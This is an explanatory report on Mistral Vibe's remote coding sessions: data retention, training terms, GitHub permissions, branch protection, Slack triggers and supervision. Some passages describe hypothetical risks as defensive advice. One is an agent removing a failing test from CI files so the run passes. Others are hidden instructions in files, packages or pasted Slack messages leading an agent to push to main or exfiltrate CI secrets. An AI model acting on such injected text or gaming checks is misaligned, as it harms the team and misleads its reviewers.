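Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), the contract on personal data that took effect on 12 March, lets business customers request documents that show how Mistral complies with it. If these aren't enough, a customer can have an independent auditor visit once a year, with 90 days' notice and at the customer's expense, which is realistic for a bank but unlikely for a five-person web shop.

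### What remains after Mistral deletes the sandbox

Mistral deletes the sandbox when a session ends. According to Mistral AI's *Security*, as of May, the company still keeps the prompts, the agent's messages, command output and the history of file changes for a period that depends on the plan.

This record can contain a lot of code. If the agent prints the file with the date check to read it, the file's text is recorded as command output. The history of file changes may include the lines the agent removed and added. A password that appears in an error message could also end up in the record. Deleting the sandbox therefore removes the working copy of the code, but not what was saved in the record.

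Mistral hasn't said how many days it keeps data from remote sessions. The closest general rule is in its privacy policy, under which Mistral keeps what users enter into the assistant, and what the assistant produces, until users delete the conversation or their account. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found this rule in both the 27 July version and the previous one. The rule probably covers coding sessions too, though the policy doesn't mention them separately.

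Businesses have different terms. Under the March addendum, Mistral keeps personal data throughout the contract, and the data is no longer accessible 30 days after the customer's access ends.

Some companies ask for zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no prompts or answers after responding. As of June, Mistral AI's *Can I activate Zero Data Retention (ZDR)?* ruled this out for Le Chat on every plan, because the assistant has to store conversations so that users can return to them. Remote sessions also have a history that users can reopen, so the same restriction very likely applies.

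### Whether Mistral may train on a session

Mistral's statements about training have changed several times, and some contradict each other. The table compares Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) with three of its later pages: *Privacy* (May 2026), *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used* (July), and *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?* (November). "Yes" means Mistral may train on the data unless the customer opts out.

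| Date | Free | Pro | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| May 2026 | Yes | No by default | No by default | No by default |
| July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No by default |

The safest reading is the latest one, in which only Enterprise customers are opted out by default. Cornelißen read the rules the same way on 19 November. He also pointed out that Mistral refers to Vibe in general, without stating explicitly whether its explanation covers coding sessions. It makes sense to assume that it does until Mistral clarifies this.

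Anyone who doesn't want this should opt out before the first session. In July, the opt-out switch was in the privacy section of Mistral's Admin Console, under Vibe. A team's administrator should check whether it covers the whole organisation or only one account.

Opting out doesn't cover feedback. On every plan, a user who clicks "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" and adds a comment allows Mistral to use the rating along with the related input and output. In a coding session, that could include part of the shop's code.

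The July privacy policy also gave code from GitHub less explicit protection against training. Mistral widened its definition of "input" to include data it accesses through services the user has connected, which seems to cover a repository. It also removed a passage that ruled out training on Enterprise data, paid API data and data from connected services. The removal doesn't prove that Mistral now trains on any of these, and its November explanation still exempts Enterprise by default. But an Enterprise customer concerned about training should have the exemption written into its own contract.

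The "preview" label may also complicate opt-outs. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), under Mistral's commercial terms of 5 August, opt-outs for other products don't carry over to "Labs or Preview Models". A language model wrote this summary and nobody checked it, so it isn't strong evidence. Still, Mistral released Medium 3.5 as a public preview, and remote sessions had the same label in early November.

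If Medium 3.5 counts as a Preview Model under the contract, Mistral could train on a customer's sessions even after the customer opts out in Vibe's settings. But the Preview Model clause may cover only experimental models that customers choose separately. A company with valuable code should ask Mistral to confirm in writing which reading is right.

According to the same summary, the August terms added "coding environment" to the definition of customer data. ConductAtlas treats this as bad for customers because it widens what Mistral may collect. It may also help them, since Mistral's promises about customer data would then apply to the coding environment. Mistral also removed breaches of confidentiality from the exceptions to its liability cap, which is more clearly bad for customers. If it leaked a customer's code, the cap on damages would now be more likely to apply.

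### Where the sandboxes run

Mistral's documentation doesn't give a location for the sandboxes, as Cornelißen also found. Only Enterprise customers can get a contractual guarantee of where their data stays.

Mistral's help centre gives the EU as the default location for its services in general. European Alternatives, a directory of European software, lists two sites in France where Mistral runs GPUs for its models. But the sandbox that runs the agent's commands may not be in the same place as those GPUs.

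Mistral also uses American companies. European Alternatives found that Vibe's web interface goes through Cloudflare, a US company that relays internet traffic. Schneider (2025) reported in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA and stops notifying* that Mistral, which had handled personal data on Google's cloud only in Ireland, had begun doing so in the United States as well.

Schneider also noticed that Mistral had stopped promising to announce every change to its list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' data. It promised to announce only new or replacement companies, so an existing one could start handling data in another country without Mistral telling customers. The March 2026 addendum contains the same limited promise. Customers who subscribe to the updates have ten days to object to a new subprocessor.

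Some European companies choose Mistral because it is French. Cornelißen notes that Mistral isn't subject to the US CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can demand data from US providers even if it is stored abroad. This distinguishes Mistral from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it matters less for remote sessions, which require a repository on GitHub. Microsoft owns GitHub, so a US company already has the code before Mistral's agent receives it.

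### What Enterprise customers can host themselves

Mistral AI's *Vibe for Code* advertises that customers can host Vibe themselves or run it on Mistral Compute or a major cloud provider, but doesn't specify whether this includes the service that creates sandboxes and runs remote sessions. "Vibe" could refer to the terminal program, which anyone can install, or to the whole assistant. An Enterprise customer that wants to run remote sessions on its own servers should have Mistral name that service in the contract.

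The model itself is easier to self-host. Companies can download the weights of Medium 3.5 and, according to Mistral, run it on as few as four GPUs. But they can't use a self-hosted model with the ordinary remote service, because Mistral doesn't allow teleport from a terminal session that uses one.

Self-hosting doesn't necessarily end all data collection. Mistral's terms for products on customers' infrastructure allow the company to create aggregated or anonymised statistics from usage events, performance, billing and feedback. The terms treat these statistics as separate from the customer's content, so they shouldn't include the source code.

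### Running Vibe in one's own sandbox

Developers can sandbox the open-source Vibe CLI without an Enterprise contract. Two guides show how, with quite different results.

Docker, the container software company, published a guide in October for running Vibe in a microVM on the developer's own machine. All outgoing connections go through a proxy, a program outside the microVM that blocks any address not on an allowlist. The guide's allowlist contains only three addresses, all Mistral's. If the agent needs to download Python packages, the developer has to add the sites that host them.

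The proxy also protects the key for Mistral's API. Inside the microVM, Vibe has the placeholder "proxy-managed" instead of the key. When Vibe sends Mistral a request, the proxy inserts the real key. A malicious package could read the placeholder but couldn't use it outside the microVM.

Docker's example is a small to-do application with three tests and one deliberate bug. When a user asks for unfinished tasks, the application returns all of them. The code applies the filter only `if completed:`, so Python skips the filter when the value is false. The correct fix is `if completed is not None:`, which applies the filter whenever the user has chosen true or false. In Docker's run, Vibe found the cause, and all three tests passed.

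This setup protects the laptop less than a remote session does. The agent edits the developer's real project folder, so a bad change appears there immediately. Docker's example limits the damage by sharing only the folder that contains the application. The project's Git history stays outside the microVM, and the developer can use it to undo the agent's edits.

Koyeb (2026) published a tutorial nine days after announcing its deal with Mistral. The tutorial's short Python script creates a sandbox on Koyeb's servers, downloads an example application and has Vibe add a personalised greeting. The script then starts the application and gives it a public web address, so the developer can try the result in a browser, which Mistral's remote sessions don't allow.

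The tutorial is less careful than Docker's guide in other ways. It puts the real API key inside the sandbox, where any program the agent runs could read it, and it sets no allowlist. It also never commits the new code, so when the developer stops the script and Koyeb deletes the sandbox, the edited file is lost unless she has copied it. The tutorial dates from February, before Vibe stopped approving actions automatically in this kind of run, so the script may now need an extra option.

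| | Mistral's remote session | Docker's guide | Koyeb's tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Mistral's servers | Developer's machine | Koyeb's servers |
| Outbound access | Managed by Mistral | Only sites the user allows | No limits set |
| Public web address | No | Not part of the setup | Yes |
| Result | Branch and pull request | Edits in the local folder | Edited files in the sandbox |
| Deletion | When the session ends | When the user removes it | When the script ends |

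Both guides reproduce the core of the service by running the same open-source agent in a separate environment, where it edits code and runs commands. Neither includes teleport, the automatic pull request, or the browser view for following a session and answering questions. A team could write scripts for some of this, but it would then have to maintain them. With Docker's setup, the developer also has to leave her computer on.

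In return, a team with its own sandbox can solve the problems that Mistral's sandbox doesn't solve. It can set an allowlist, prepare an image with the right tools, connect a test database and, with suitable hardware, provide a GPU.

Some code still leaves the company if Vibe uses Mistral's API, because the agent sends the model whatever it needs to read. Under the November 2025 privacy policy, Mistral kept most API inputs and outputs for 30 days to check for abuse, unless the customer had arranged zero data retention. That limit is clearer than the one for remote sessions.

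To avoid sending code to Mistral, a team has to use another model provider or run a model itself. Mistral documents how to connect the CLI to other providers. Brethof AI's *Mistral Vibe CLI review* confirms that version 3.0.1 works this way without a Mistral account, although the reviewers had to write the configuration by hand. They connected Vibe to Ollama, a program for running and accessing models, on their own server, but the model itself was in the cloud, so their prompts still left their own machines.

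To keep everything private, the team would need to run the CLI, the sandbox and a model such as Medium 3.5 on its own machines. It would also need to turn off Vibe's telemetry (automatic usage and crash reports), which Brethof AI found was on by default. Four suitable GPUs cost far more than a Pro subscription, so self-hosting makes sense mainly for organisations that already have them or can't let their code leave the premises.

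## Acting on GitHub in the developer's name

Mistral's agent works on GitHub with the developer's rights. When it pushes the leap-day fix and opens the pull request, GitHub shows her as the author. This is delegated access, where a person lets a program act for her within limits without giving it her password. It affects which code the agent can reach, who can approve its work and what the project's history shows.

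### The Mistral GitHub App and its two tokens

The agent gets its access through the Mistral GitHub App, a program registered with GitHub that asks for specific permissions. Someone first installs the app on a GitHub account or organisation and chooses which repositories it may use. A team needs only one installation, but each developer who wants to run remote sessions must then authorise the app to act on their behalf.

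The app identifies itself to GitHub with tokens, long strings that work like passwords. Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, as of late May 2026, describes two of them. The agent uses one, the user access token, to clone repositories, push commits and open pull requests. Mistral says this token allows only what both the developer and the app may do. In GitHub's example, an app that can write to a repository acts for a user who can only read it, so the token can only read. Likewise, a developer who can change a repository's settings doesn't pass that power to the agent unless the app also has it.

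One benefit is that the agent loses access when the developer does. If a company removes a departing contractor from its GitHub organisation, the app can no longer open the company's private code on her behalf, even though it is still installed there.

The app uses the installation access token to act as itself. The token's access depends only on the app's permissions, and GitHub attributes actions taken with it to the app. GitHub recommends it for automation without user input. Mistral reserves it for app-level actions "when those actions are live", so it probably made little use of the token in May. The token could matter more if Mistral lets events on GitHub start sessions, because there may then be no developer whose rights also limit the agent.

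Mistral recommends giving the app access to selected repositories only. The alternative, "all repositories", automatically includes any that the organisation creates later. This matters because the user access token is inside the sandbox, where a malicious package might steal it and act as the developer. GitHub limits the token to what the user can access, what the app has permission to do and the accounts where the app is installed, but it doesn't limit the token to a particular Vibe project. Unless Mistral narrows the token further, someone who stole it from a session on the shop's code could perhaps also read the company's other repositories.

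### What the agent can and can't do in a repository

In a repository it has access to, the agent can do everything the leap-day fix requires, from reading files to opening the pull request. According to Mistral, it can't:

- read or change repositories that the developer hasn't authorised
- bypass branch protection, required reviews or required status checks (tests and other automatic checks that must pass before a merge)
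- bypass CODEOWNERS, a file that names who must approve changes to particular parts of the code

Mistral's lists of what the agent can and can't do don't mention merging pull requests, but its description of sessions leaves the decision to merge to the developer.

It is also unclear whether the agent can change the files that control a team's CI. Teams that use GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service, keep these files in the `.github/workflows` folder, and an app needs a separate permission to edit them. Mistral's documentation doesn't list the app's exact permissions, but GitHub shows them during installation. An agent that can edit these files could make a failing CI run pass by removing the failing test from it. The team can guard against this by naming a code owner for the folder. If Mistral later asks for more permissions, the app keeps its existing ones until the account's owner approves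 the change.

### How GitHub's rules apply to the agent

Suppose the shop requires one approval and passing tests for every change to main, and a colleague, Jonas, is the code owner of the payment folder. The agent can still push to its own branch, because these rules cover only main, but GitHub rejects any attempt to push straight to main. If the agent's date fix also changes a file in the payment folder, Jonas has to approve the pull request.

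GitHub enforces these rules on its own servers, so they apply even if the agent misunderstands its task or follows instructions hidden in a file. If the agent tries to break one, it gets the same error message an employee would.

GitHub's *About protected branches* describes some gaps in the branch protection rules. The biggest is that, by default, the rules don't apply to people with admin rights to the repository. A user access token can do what its owner can do, within the app's permissions, so an administrator's agent may be able to push to a protected main branch. That would contradict Mistral's statement that the agent can't bypass branch protection. Neither company describes this exact case, but it could easily come up in a small firm, where the person who starts the sessions often owns the repository. The setting "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" applies the rules to administrators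 too, so it is worth turning on for any repository used with remote sessions.

Approvals can also go out of date. Say Jonas approves the date fix, and the developer then asks the agent to handle time zones as well. The agent pushes more code to the same pull request, and by default Jonas's approval still counts, although he hasn't seen the new code. GitHub has an option that cancels approvals when the code changes.

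Requiring a status check doesn't guarantee that the code passed it. GitHub also accepts a required check that the CI system skipped, and any person or integration with write access can set a check's result unless the team specifies which app the result must come from.

### Pushing to an unprotected main branch

Mistral's documentation describes no safeguard that would stop the agent from pushing to main in a repository without branch protection. The agent normally creates a branch and opens a pull request, but this workflow isn't technically enforced. Mistral says the agent can commit and push to the repository, and recommends branch protection for sensitive branches. Without that protection, a push to main would probably succeed if the developer wrote "just push the fix" or a misleading file in the repository contained the same instruction.

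Some shops publish every change to the main branch automatically, so customers could be using an untested order form within minutes. The team could normally undo the change using Git's history. A force push, which overwrites a branch's history, would make this harder. GitHub blocks force pushes by default only on protected branches.

GitHub's free plan offers branch protection only for public repositories, so a small company with private code needs a paid GitHub plan as well as its Vibe subscription. Otherwise, it could give the agent a separate copy of the repository and transfer finished changes by hand. This is tedious, but sensible if changes to the main branch go directly to a live shop.

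GitHub limits its own agent, Copilot cloud agent, more tightly. The agent can push to only one branch, either a new one or the branch of the pull request where someone asked for its help, and it can't run `git push` itself. It therefore can't overwrite main by mistake, even if the team has set up no branch protection. Mistral could add a similar restriction, which would most help the small projects that are least likely to have their own rules.

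### Who may approve the pull request

Authors can't approve their own pull requests, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. The developer counts as the author of a pull request that Vibe opens, so she can't approve it. If the main branch requires one approval, someone else has to give it. If it requires none, she can merge the agent's work without anyone else reading it.

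If a bot were the author, this safeguard would fail without an extra rule. The developer could ask the bot for a fix and then approve it herself, because GitHub would see two different accounts. One person and her agent could then satisfy a rule meant to involve two people. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes a special exception for Copilot, under which the approval of the person who requested the work doesn't count. Mistral gets the same result from the ordinary rule because its agent acts in the developer's name.

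The ordinary rule against approving your own pull request compares accounts and doesn't check whether a person is behind them. In the Cursor forum thread *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a user wanted one Cursor automation to approve low-risk changes made by another. GitHub blocked this because both used the account "cursor[bot]", so the user proposed setting up a second GitHub app for the approvals.

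GitHub announced on 1 September that Copilot's code reviewer can now give an approval that counts towards the number required (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. GitHub's help page on approvals still states that Copilot's reviews don't count, but the announcement is newer. If a team turns the feature on, a developer could have Vibe write a fix and Copilot approve it, then merge it herself without a second person reading the code. A team that requires an approval because it wants a second human reader should leave the feature off.

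Another loophole arises when the developer sends the agent to work on a colleague's branch. If Jonas opened the pull request, he is the author, so the developer could approve commits that her own agent added. GitHub has an option for this too, which requires the latest changes to be approved by someone other than the person who last pushed. Since the agent pushes with the developer's token, GitHub should treat the push as hers and require another reviewer.

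A developer who works alone has nobody else to approve her pull requests, so a required approval would block all of them unless she used her administrator's exemption, which the agent might then also be able to use. Required status checks suit her better. The main branch would accept only commits that have passed the tests, and she could apply the rule to herself without getting stuck.

### How a later reader can tell that an agent wrote the code

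If a new colleague finds an odd line in the date check a year later and looks up who wrote it, Git shows the developer's name. He can ask her about it, but she may only have skimmed that line before the merge.

Mistral confirms that both the commit and the pull request carry the developer's GitHub identity. It says the commit author also depends on her "local Git config". This presumably means the Git settings inside the sandbox, since the sandbox can't reach her laptop.

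The agent leaves some traces, but most are hard for the new colleague to find. When an app posts a comment for a user, GitHub puts the app's small badge on the user's picture, and it probably does the same for a pull request. A Git commit has no such picture, so the badge is unlikely to help someone reading the code's history. The organisation's audit log, which few developers ever check, lists the developer as the person who acted but records that the action came through a "GitHub App user-to-server token". Vibe's session history would be the most informative record, but in June only the person who started the session could see it.

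The commit message is more likely to show Vibe's involvement. In a public pull request from May to OpenSpec (2026), an open-source project that was adding support for Vibe, commits end with "Generated by Mistral Vibe" and a line naming Vibe as co-author. The contributors also signed these commits cryptographically. Developers usually keep their signing keys on their own machines, so the commits probably came from the terminal version. Remote sessions may well add the same lines, since they share the terminal version's core engine, but Mistral doesn't document this. As of late November, Mistral's list of options for the terminal version included no setting for these lines.

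Even where an agent adds such a line by default, a missing line is weak evidence that a person wrote the commit. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026) shows how users of OpenAI's terminal agent can turn the line off by leaving one setting blank. It also describes a script that adds the line to every commit, including those a person wrote. Teams that want a reliable record should tell the agent to name itself in each commit message, and reviewers should check for this before merging.

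### Developer's name or bot's name

GitHub made a different choice for Copilot, which works under its own name. The table compares the two designs.

| | Vibe remote session | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the pull request | The developer | Copilot |
| Author of the commits | The developer | Copilot, with the developer as co-author |
| Where the agent can push | Any branch open to both the developer and the app | One branch |
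| Developer's own approval | Not possible, because she is the author | Doesn't count, under a special rule |
| CI through GitHub Actions | Probably starts at once | Waits for a person's click by default |
| Link from a commit to the session log | Not documented | Yes |

The main advantage of a bot identity is a clear history. A new colleague who found an odd line would see that Copilot wrote it, and could follow a link from the commit to the session log if he had access. The company could also count how many of its bugs came from the agent's commits. Copilot signs its commits, so GitHub can confirm that nobody altered them. Mistral doesn't mention whether Vibe signs its commits, so a team that requires signing should try a small session before relying on it.

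A separate identity also lets GitHub trust the agent less than it trusts an employee. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. Copilot's code doesn't run in GitHub Actions until a person approves the run, because CI jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets.

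Pushing in the developer's name is a weakness of Mistral's design because the push most likely starts CI immediately, as any colleague's would. Hidden text in a package could cause the agent to add a test that sends out every password it can find. The sandbox may contain little worth stealing, but the CI server may have the password for the real customer database, and the test would run there before anyone had read it. Teams that use remote sessions should keep production secrets out of CI jobs that run on unmerged code.

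GitHub's caution slows the work, because the developer doesn't find out whether the tests pass until someone clicks the button. Administrators have been able to skip this step since March. The bot identity also made pull requests harder to find, because a search for the developer's pull requests left out those Copilot had written for her. GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026) announced a fix in June.

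The best argument for using the developer's name is that she is responsible for the work. She chose the task and wrote the prompt, so she should be able to explain the result, and her colleagues know whom to ask. The company also doesn't need to add exceptions to its permissions and approval rules for a new kind of account. GitHub accepts this reasoning in one case. When Copilot runs on a schedule or after an event, GitHub attributes the work to the person who set up the automation, and that person can't approve it.

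Mistral's choice to act in the developer's name is reasonable for pull requests, but GitHub's approach is better for commits, because people read them long after the session. Mistral could keep the developer as the author and still document a co-author line and a link to the session. Until it does, a bank or medical software company that must later show who wrote what will probably be better off with a bot identity.

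### Organisations, revoking access and GitLab

A developer with a paid Vibe plan may still be unable to start a remote session on her employer's code right away. The organisation's owner may first have to approve the app. If the company uses single sign-on, which gives employees one login for all their work tools, the developer may also need an active login before she authorises the app. If she has only read access to the repository, the agent can finish its work and then fail to push it.

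The limit of one GitHub owner per project is a nuisance when a fix involves two organisations. If an outside agency maintains the shop's payment library in its own GitHub organisation, the developer needs a second project and a second session to change it. She gets two pull requests and has to make sure the changes work together.

A developer can withdraw her authorisation in her GitHub settings, and an organisation's owner can remove the app or reduce its list of repositories. Mistral says this stops new sessions from reaching the code, but doesn't say what happens to running ones. It listed lost GitHub access as a possible reason for a session that seems stuck, so a running agent probably can't push any more. The copy of the code already in the sandbox would remain until the session ends. Branches and pull requests stay on GitHub until someone deletes or closes them by hand.

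As of 22 November, Mistral still limited projects to GitHub repositories, so remote sessions didn't work with GitLab, GitHub's main competitor. Heise mentioned GitLab in its May test, but only as a source of context for the VS Code extension. A team on GitLab can use the Vibe CLI on its own machines. It could also copy its code to GitHub for remote sessions, but pull requests would appear there, away from the team's usual reviews and tests, and a developer would have to move each finished branch back to GitLab.

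## Starting a session from Slack and other work tools

When a coding agent "integrates with Slack," the workplace chat program, it may post its results there, read messages there while it works, or let people start it from a conversation. Suppose a customer complains about the leap-day crash and the shop's staff discuss it in Slack. If the agent can only post results, a developer would have to start the session elsewhere, and the agent would then post a link to the pull request in Slack. An agent that can read Slack could look up the complaint. A support employee can put the agent to work from the discussion itself only if Slack can start a session.

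In April, Mistral listed Slack and Teams only as apps "for reporting". On 28 May, it said that apps such as Slack would be able to trigger sessions, "coming in June". Mistral has since documented the whole procedure for doing this, but on 29 November it still described the feature as in "progressive rollout" and asked readers to "stay tuned".

### What works in Slack so far

The June date slipped by at least five months. In July, Mistral's listing in Slack's app directory described an app for asking questions about Slack data, automating workflows and creating agents, but didn't mention coding sessions. Mistral's changelog had no entry for Slack triggers by mid-November, and Cornelißen's 19 November list of places to start a cloud session didn't include Slack. Some customers may already have the feature, since a progressive rollout usually reaches a few accounts first, but most probably don't.

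Support for reading from Slack is more developed. It relies on a connector, a ready-made link that lets the agent use another service's data and functions. According to Mistral's *Connectors*, a July page for administrators, an organisation can connect Slack once for all its members. Members can then search messages, read channels, send messages and edit Slack's shared documents through Mistral without signing in individually. An administrator can allow all, some or none of these functions.

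A company can therefore install the app and ask Vibe about old Slack messages but still be unable to start a coding session. The easiest way to check is to mention Vibe under a harmless request, such as correcting a typo, and see whether it posts a link to a session.

Reporting, which Mistral announced first, is the least documented of the three. According to the documentation, the app posts a link when it creates the session, but Mistral doesn't describe a message when the work is finished. The agent might send one through the Slack connector, if remote sessions can use it. GitHub's own apps for Slack and Teams can already announce new pull requests, so this gap matters less than it seems to.

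Mistral's competitors also offered Slack integration before Mistral did. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Code and Slack* described coding sessions that start from Slack, post status updates in the thread, and end with a link for opening the pull request. In August, Slack launched Slack Code, which puts coding agents into dedicated channels where a team can watch and steer them. *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) named agents from Anthropic, Cognition, GitHub and Vercel as part of the launch, but not Mistral's.

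### From a mention to a session

An administrator of the company's Mistral organisation has to connect Slack in the admin settings, and may need approval from the Slack workspace's owner. Each Mistral organisation can connect to only one workspace, so a company with separate workspaces for its shop and warehouse has to choose one.

After that, someone mentions Vibe in a thread. The app reads the thread and works out which Vibe project and GitHub repository the request concerns. If more than one fits, it asks which to use. It may also ask which branch to use, or whether the person wants a pull request or only an investigation. People answer in the thread. The app then creates a remote session and posts the link, and the agent works in its sandbox as usual. The session may end in a branch or pull request, or in a summary if no code needs to change.

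The app establishes which repository to use before it creates the session, so a delay in answering that question shouldn't count towards the three-hour limit on waiting, though delays in answering later questions probably do.

It is less clear who in the company can start a session from Slack. Mistral's guide is written for users who have already connected the app to a Vibe account and to GitHub repositories. A support employee who has neither probably can't start a session, even though she can see the app in Slack, and would have to ask a developer to mention Vibe for her. If sessions are still private, as they were in June, the session link won't help her, and she will have to follow the work through the pull request.

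### Turning a support thread into a request

Suppose Amira from support writes in Slack that a customer wants flowers delivered to a wedding on 29 February 2028, but the order form crashes when he picks the date. She pastes in the error message. Jonas replies that 28 February works and suggests removing the 29th from the calendar for now. The shop's manager objects because people get married on the 29th too. Jonas agrees and asks everyone to leave the payment folder alone while he rewrites it.

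Mistral provides a template for such cases. A developer who has read the thread could fill it in like this:

| Part of the template | Request |
|---|---|
| Task | @Vibe fix the order form crash described above |
| Repo/project | web-shop |
| Goal | Customers can place an order for 29 February 2028 |
| Constraints | Keep the date in the calendar, and don't change the payment folder |
| Validation | Test that the form accepts 29 February 2028 and rejects 29 February 2027, then run the order-form tests |
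| Output | Open a PR if the cause is clear; otherwise summarise what you found |

Naming the repository means the agent doesn't have to ask which one to use, and keeps it out of other code, such as the shop's mobile app. The goal describes what a customer should be able to do, so a reviewer can check it without knowing how the agent fixed the bug. The test for 2027 is there because a careless fix might accept 29 February in every year.

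The last line lets the agent stop without writing code. If the crash comes from the payment folder, the agent can't fix it without breaking a constraint, and a summary would be more useful to Jonas than a clumsy workaround. For alerts, Mistral similarly suggests that the agent begin with a summary and open a pull request only if the change is low risk.

If the developer types only "@Vibe fix this", the agent still has the error message, and a good model might well infer the intended fix. It could instead follow Jonas's first suggestion and remove 29 February from the calendar. That would stop the crash, and the existing tests would probably pass, but the customer still couldn't order his flowers. Mistral advises against "fix this" when the thread has no logs or description of the expected behaviour. Even in a detailed thread like this one, the longer request is worth the extra minute because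 it records which of the suggestions the team agreed on.

### Where thread context helps and where it misleads

The main benefit of starting from the thread is that nobody has to copy it. GitLab's *Transformez vos conversations Slack en logiciels fiables, plus rapidement*, a November announcement of a similar Slack agent, points out that someone normally has to reread the discussion and transfer the decisions to a ticket, and may miss a detail buried in a reply. GitLab is selling a product, but the problem is familiar. A developer who retypes Amira's report might leave out the exact error message, which the agent needs to find the faulty line.

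However, a thread contains people's wrong guesses alongside the right answer, and sometimes two unrelated bugs. If Jonas and the manager had settled their disagreement on the phone, the thread would end with his suggestion to remove the date, and nothing in it would show that the team had rejected the idea. An old thread may also be out of date, since Jonas may have finished with the payment folder weeks ago. A customer's message that someone has pasted in could even contain instructions meant for the agent.

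Support threads also tend to include names, addresses and order numbers. Some of this could end up in the pull request description, which anyone can read if the repository is public. It makes sense to tell the agent to leave out customer details. Mistral also warns users not to paste passwords or other secrets into Slack.

Mistral promises not to train its models on thread content that users share with the app, but that promise may not cover the code the agent reads during the session.

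### Connectors and triggers for other tools

A connector is useful only once the agent is running. A trigger starts the agent when something happens, such as a new bug report or a failed test. Mistral's April announcement didn't separate the two clearly when it wrote that Vibe "plugs into" other tools. This is how things stand for the tools besides Slack:

| Tool | April announcement | Connector in Mistral's June directory | Can start a remote session |
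|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | For issues | Yes | Not documented |
| Jira | For issues | Yes, through Atlassian | Not documented |
| Sentry | For incidents | Yes | Not documented |
| Microsoft Teams | For reporting | No | Not documented |
| GitHub events | Not mentioned | Yes, for GitHub itself | Planned as of mid-June |

**Linear and Jira.** If the leap-day bug has a Jira ticket, a developer with the connector can give the agent the ticket number and have it read the description. Mistral doesn't document assigning a ticket to Vibe as a way to start work. Mistral's *Bringing more control over your connectors* (2026) announced on 24 June that "async agents" can reach Jira, Linear, Outlook, Notion and Confluence. That presumably includes remote sessions, but the *Connectors* page for coders covers only the terminal. Until Mistral explains how this works in the browser, it is safer to paste the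 ticket's text into the prompt.

An agent can cite a ticket number in a pull request without having read the ticket. In the security example on Mistral's product page, the pull request refers to ticket SEC-1042, but the user had typed that number into the prompt, and none of the agent's seven actions opened the ticket.

**Sentry.** The connector should let an agent look up the details of a crash, such as the line of code where it happened. If the shop's Sentry alerts already arrive in a Slack channel, the developer could start a session by mentioning Vibe under one, once the rollout reaches her company. Mistral lists alerts among the suitable starting points, but a person still has to notice the alert and decide to act on it.

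Mistral has an agent that starts from alerts, but in Studio, its developer platform, rather than in Vibe. Thomas's *Mistral donne des tâches à ses agents IA* describes this example from the November announcement of new Studio features. When an alert arrives, the agent follows the team's written procedure, asks permission before any sensitive action and posts its findings in Slack. Mistral's own engineers use it to begin investigating technical problems. Vibe subscribers can't assume from this that remote sessions can also start from alerts.

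Mistral's directory of more than 60 integrations included Outlook and SharePoint in June, but not Microsoft Teams. An administrator could add Teams as a custom connector. Mistral's *MCP Connectors* explains how to do this in Work mode for any service that supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and tools. The administrator's company would need a server that links Teams to MCP, and Mistral warns that it can't vouch for servers run by others. Even then, the agent could only read or post messages, so Teams users would still have to start sessions somewhere else.

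**GitHub events** would be the most useful triggers for many developers, because a failed CI run or a reviewer's comment could start the agent without any copying and pasting. Mistral listed this feature as planned in mid-June but hadn't announced it in its changelog by mid-November. In the meantime, a team can have its CI server run the Vibe CLI after such an event.

Event triggers would also make it unclear whose name should appear on a fix, since nobody types a prompt when a test fails at night. In its June post on connectors, Mistral argued that automated work should run on behalf of a user or under a separate service account, and should never impersonate the person who wrote the automation. If Mistral applies this to GitHub and opens such pull requests under the app's name, the developer who set up the trigger might be able to approve them. Teams should check this before turning the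 feature on. They should also limit how often it can run, because an agent whose fix fails the tests could otherwise keep starting new sessions.

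## Supervising an agent while the developer is away

In April, Mistral advertised coding sessions that work through long tasks "while you're away". But in May it advised developers to review the agent's activity while the session runs, and in its quickstart, as of late November, it tells them to watch the agent as it clones the repository and runs commands. A developer who starts a session and goes home can't do this, so she needs to know which kinds of supervision still work without her.

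The developer can see what the agent does, answer its questions, approve an action beforehand, or stop the session. Questions and approvals look similar but protect against different problems. The agent asks a question when it is unsure, for example about when a subscription that starts on 29 February should renew. An approval request comes from a rule, such as "ask before every shell command", and appears even when the agent is confident. An agent that has misunderstood its task may not ask any questions, and then only an approval request or stopping the session would help.

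Mistral announced several of these controls before they were ready:

| | Announced | Mid-June 2026 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching progress | April | Available, with a fuller view of code changes planned | Available on 8 November |
| Questions | April | Available | Available on 8 November |
| Notifications | April | Planned | No announced release by mid-November |
| Approvals | April and May | Planned | Probably available in some form by 27 November |
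| Steering (redirecting the agent as it works) | Not in either post | Planned | Probably available by 29 November, at least to some customers |
| Stopping a session | Not in either post | Planned | Unclear |

Mistral's changelog lists no new controls for remote sessions between 28 May and mid-November. This is weak evidence that Mistral added none, because the changelog leaves out September's merger of Chat and Work.

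### Watching the work

The developer follows a session mainly through the activity stream, a chronological list of the agent's commands and their output. Mistral calls it an "audit log" and says every command and file change is visible while the session lasts.

In April, Mistral promised that developers could also inspect file diffs, which show the exact lines the agent removed and added. In May, Mistral repeated that they could do this while the agent was writing. The June documentation describes only a list of changed files, and Mistral was still planning a "rich in-app diff and review UI". A simpler view of the changes may have existed by then. If not, the developer could see that the agent had edited the date check, but she might have had to wait for the branch on GitHub to see what it had changed.

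A more basic limit is that the stream lists the commands, but a command can do things that it doesn't print. When the agent installs a package, the developer sees the install command and perhaps a line saying that it succeeded. If the package's setup program also contacted an unknown server, the stream might not show it. Watching the stream is a good way to catch the agent deleting the wrong folder, but it's unreliable for detecting a program that conceals what it does.

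Mistral also advertises running many sessions in parallel. In June, a sidebar showed all of a developer's active sessions, which is enough to find the one waiting for a reply. Reading five activity streams at once is hardly realistic, and a developer who tried would lose most of the time she hoped to save.

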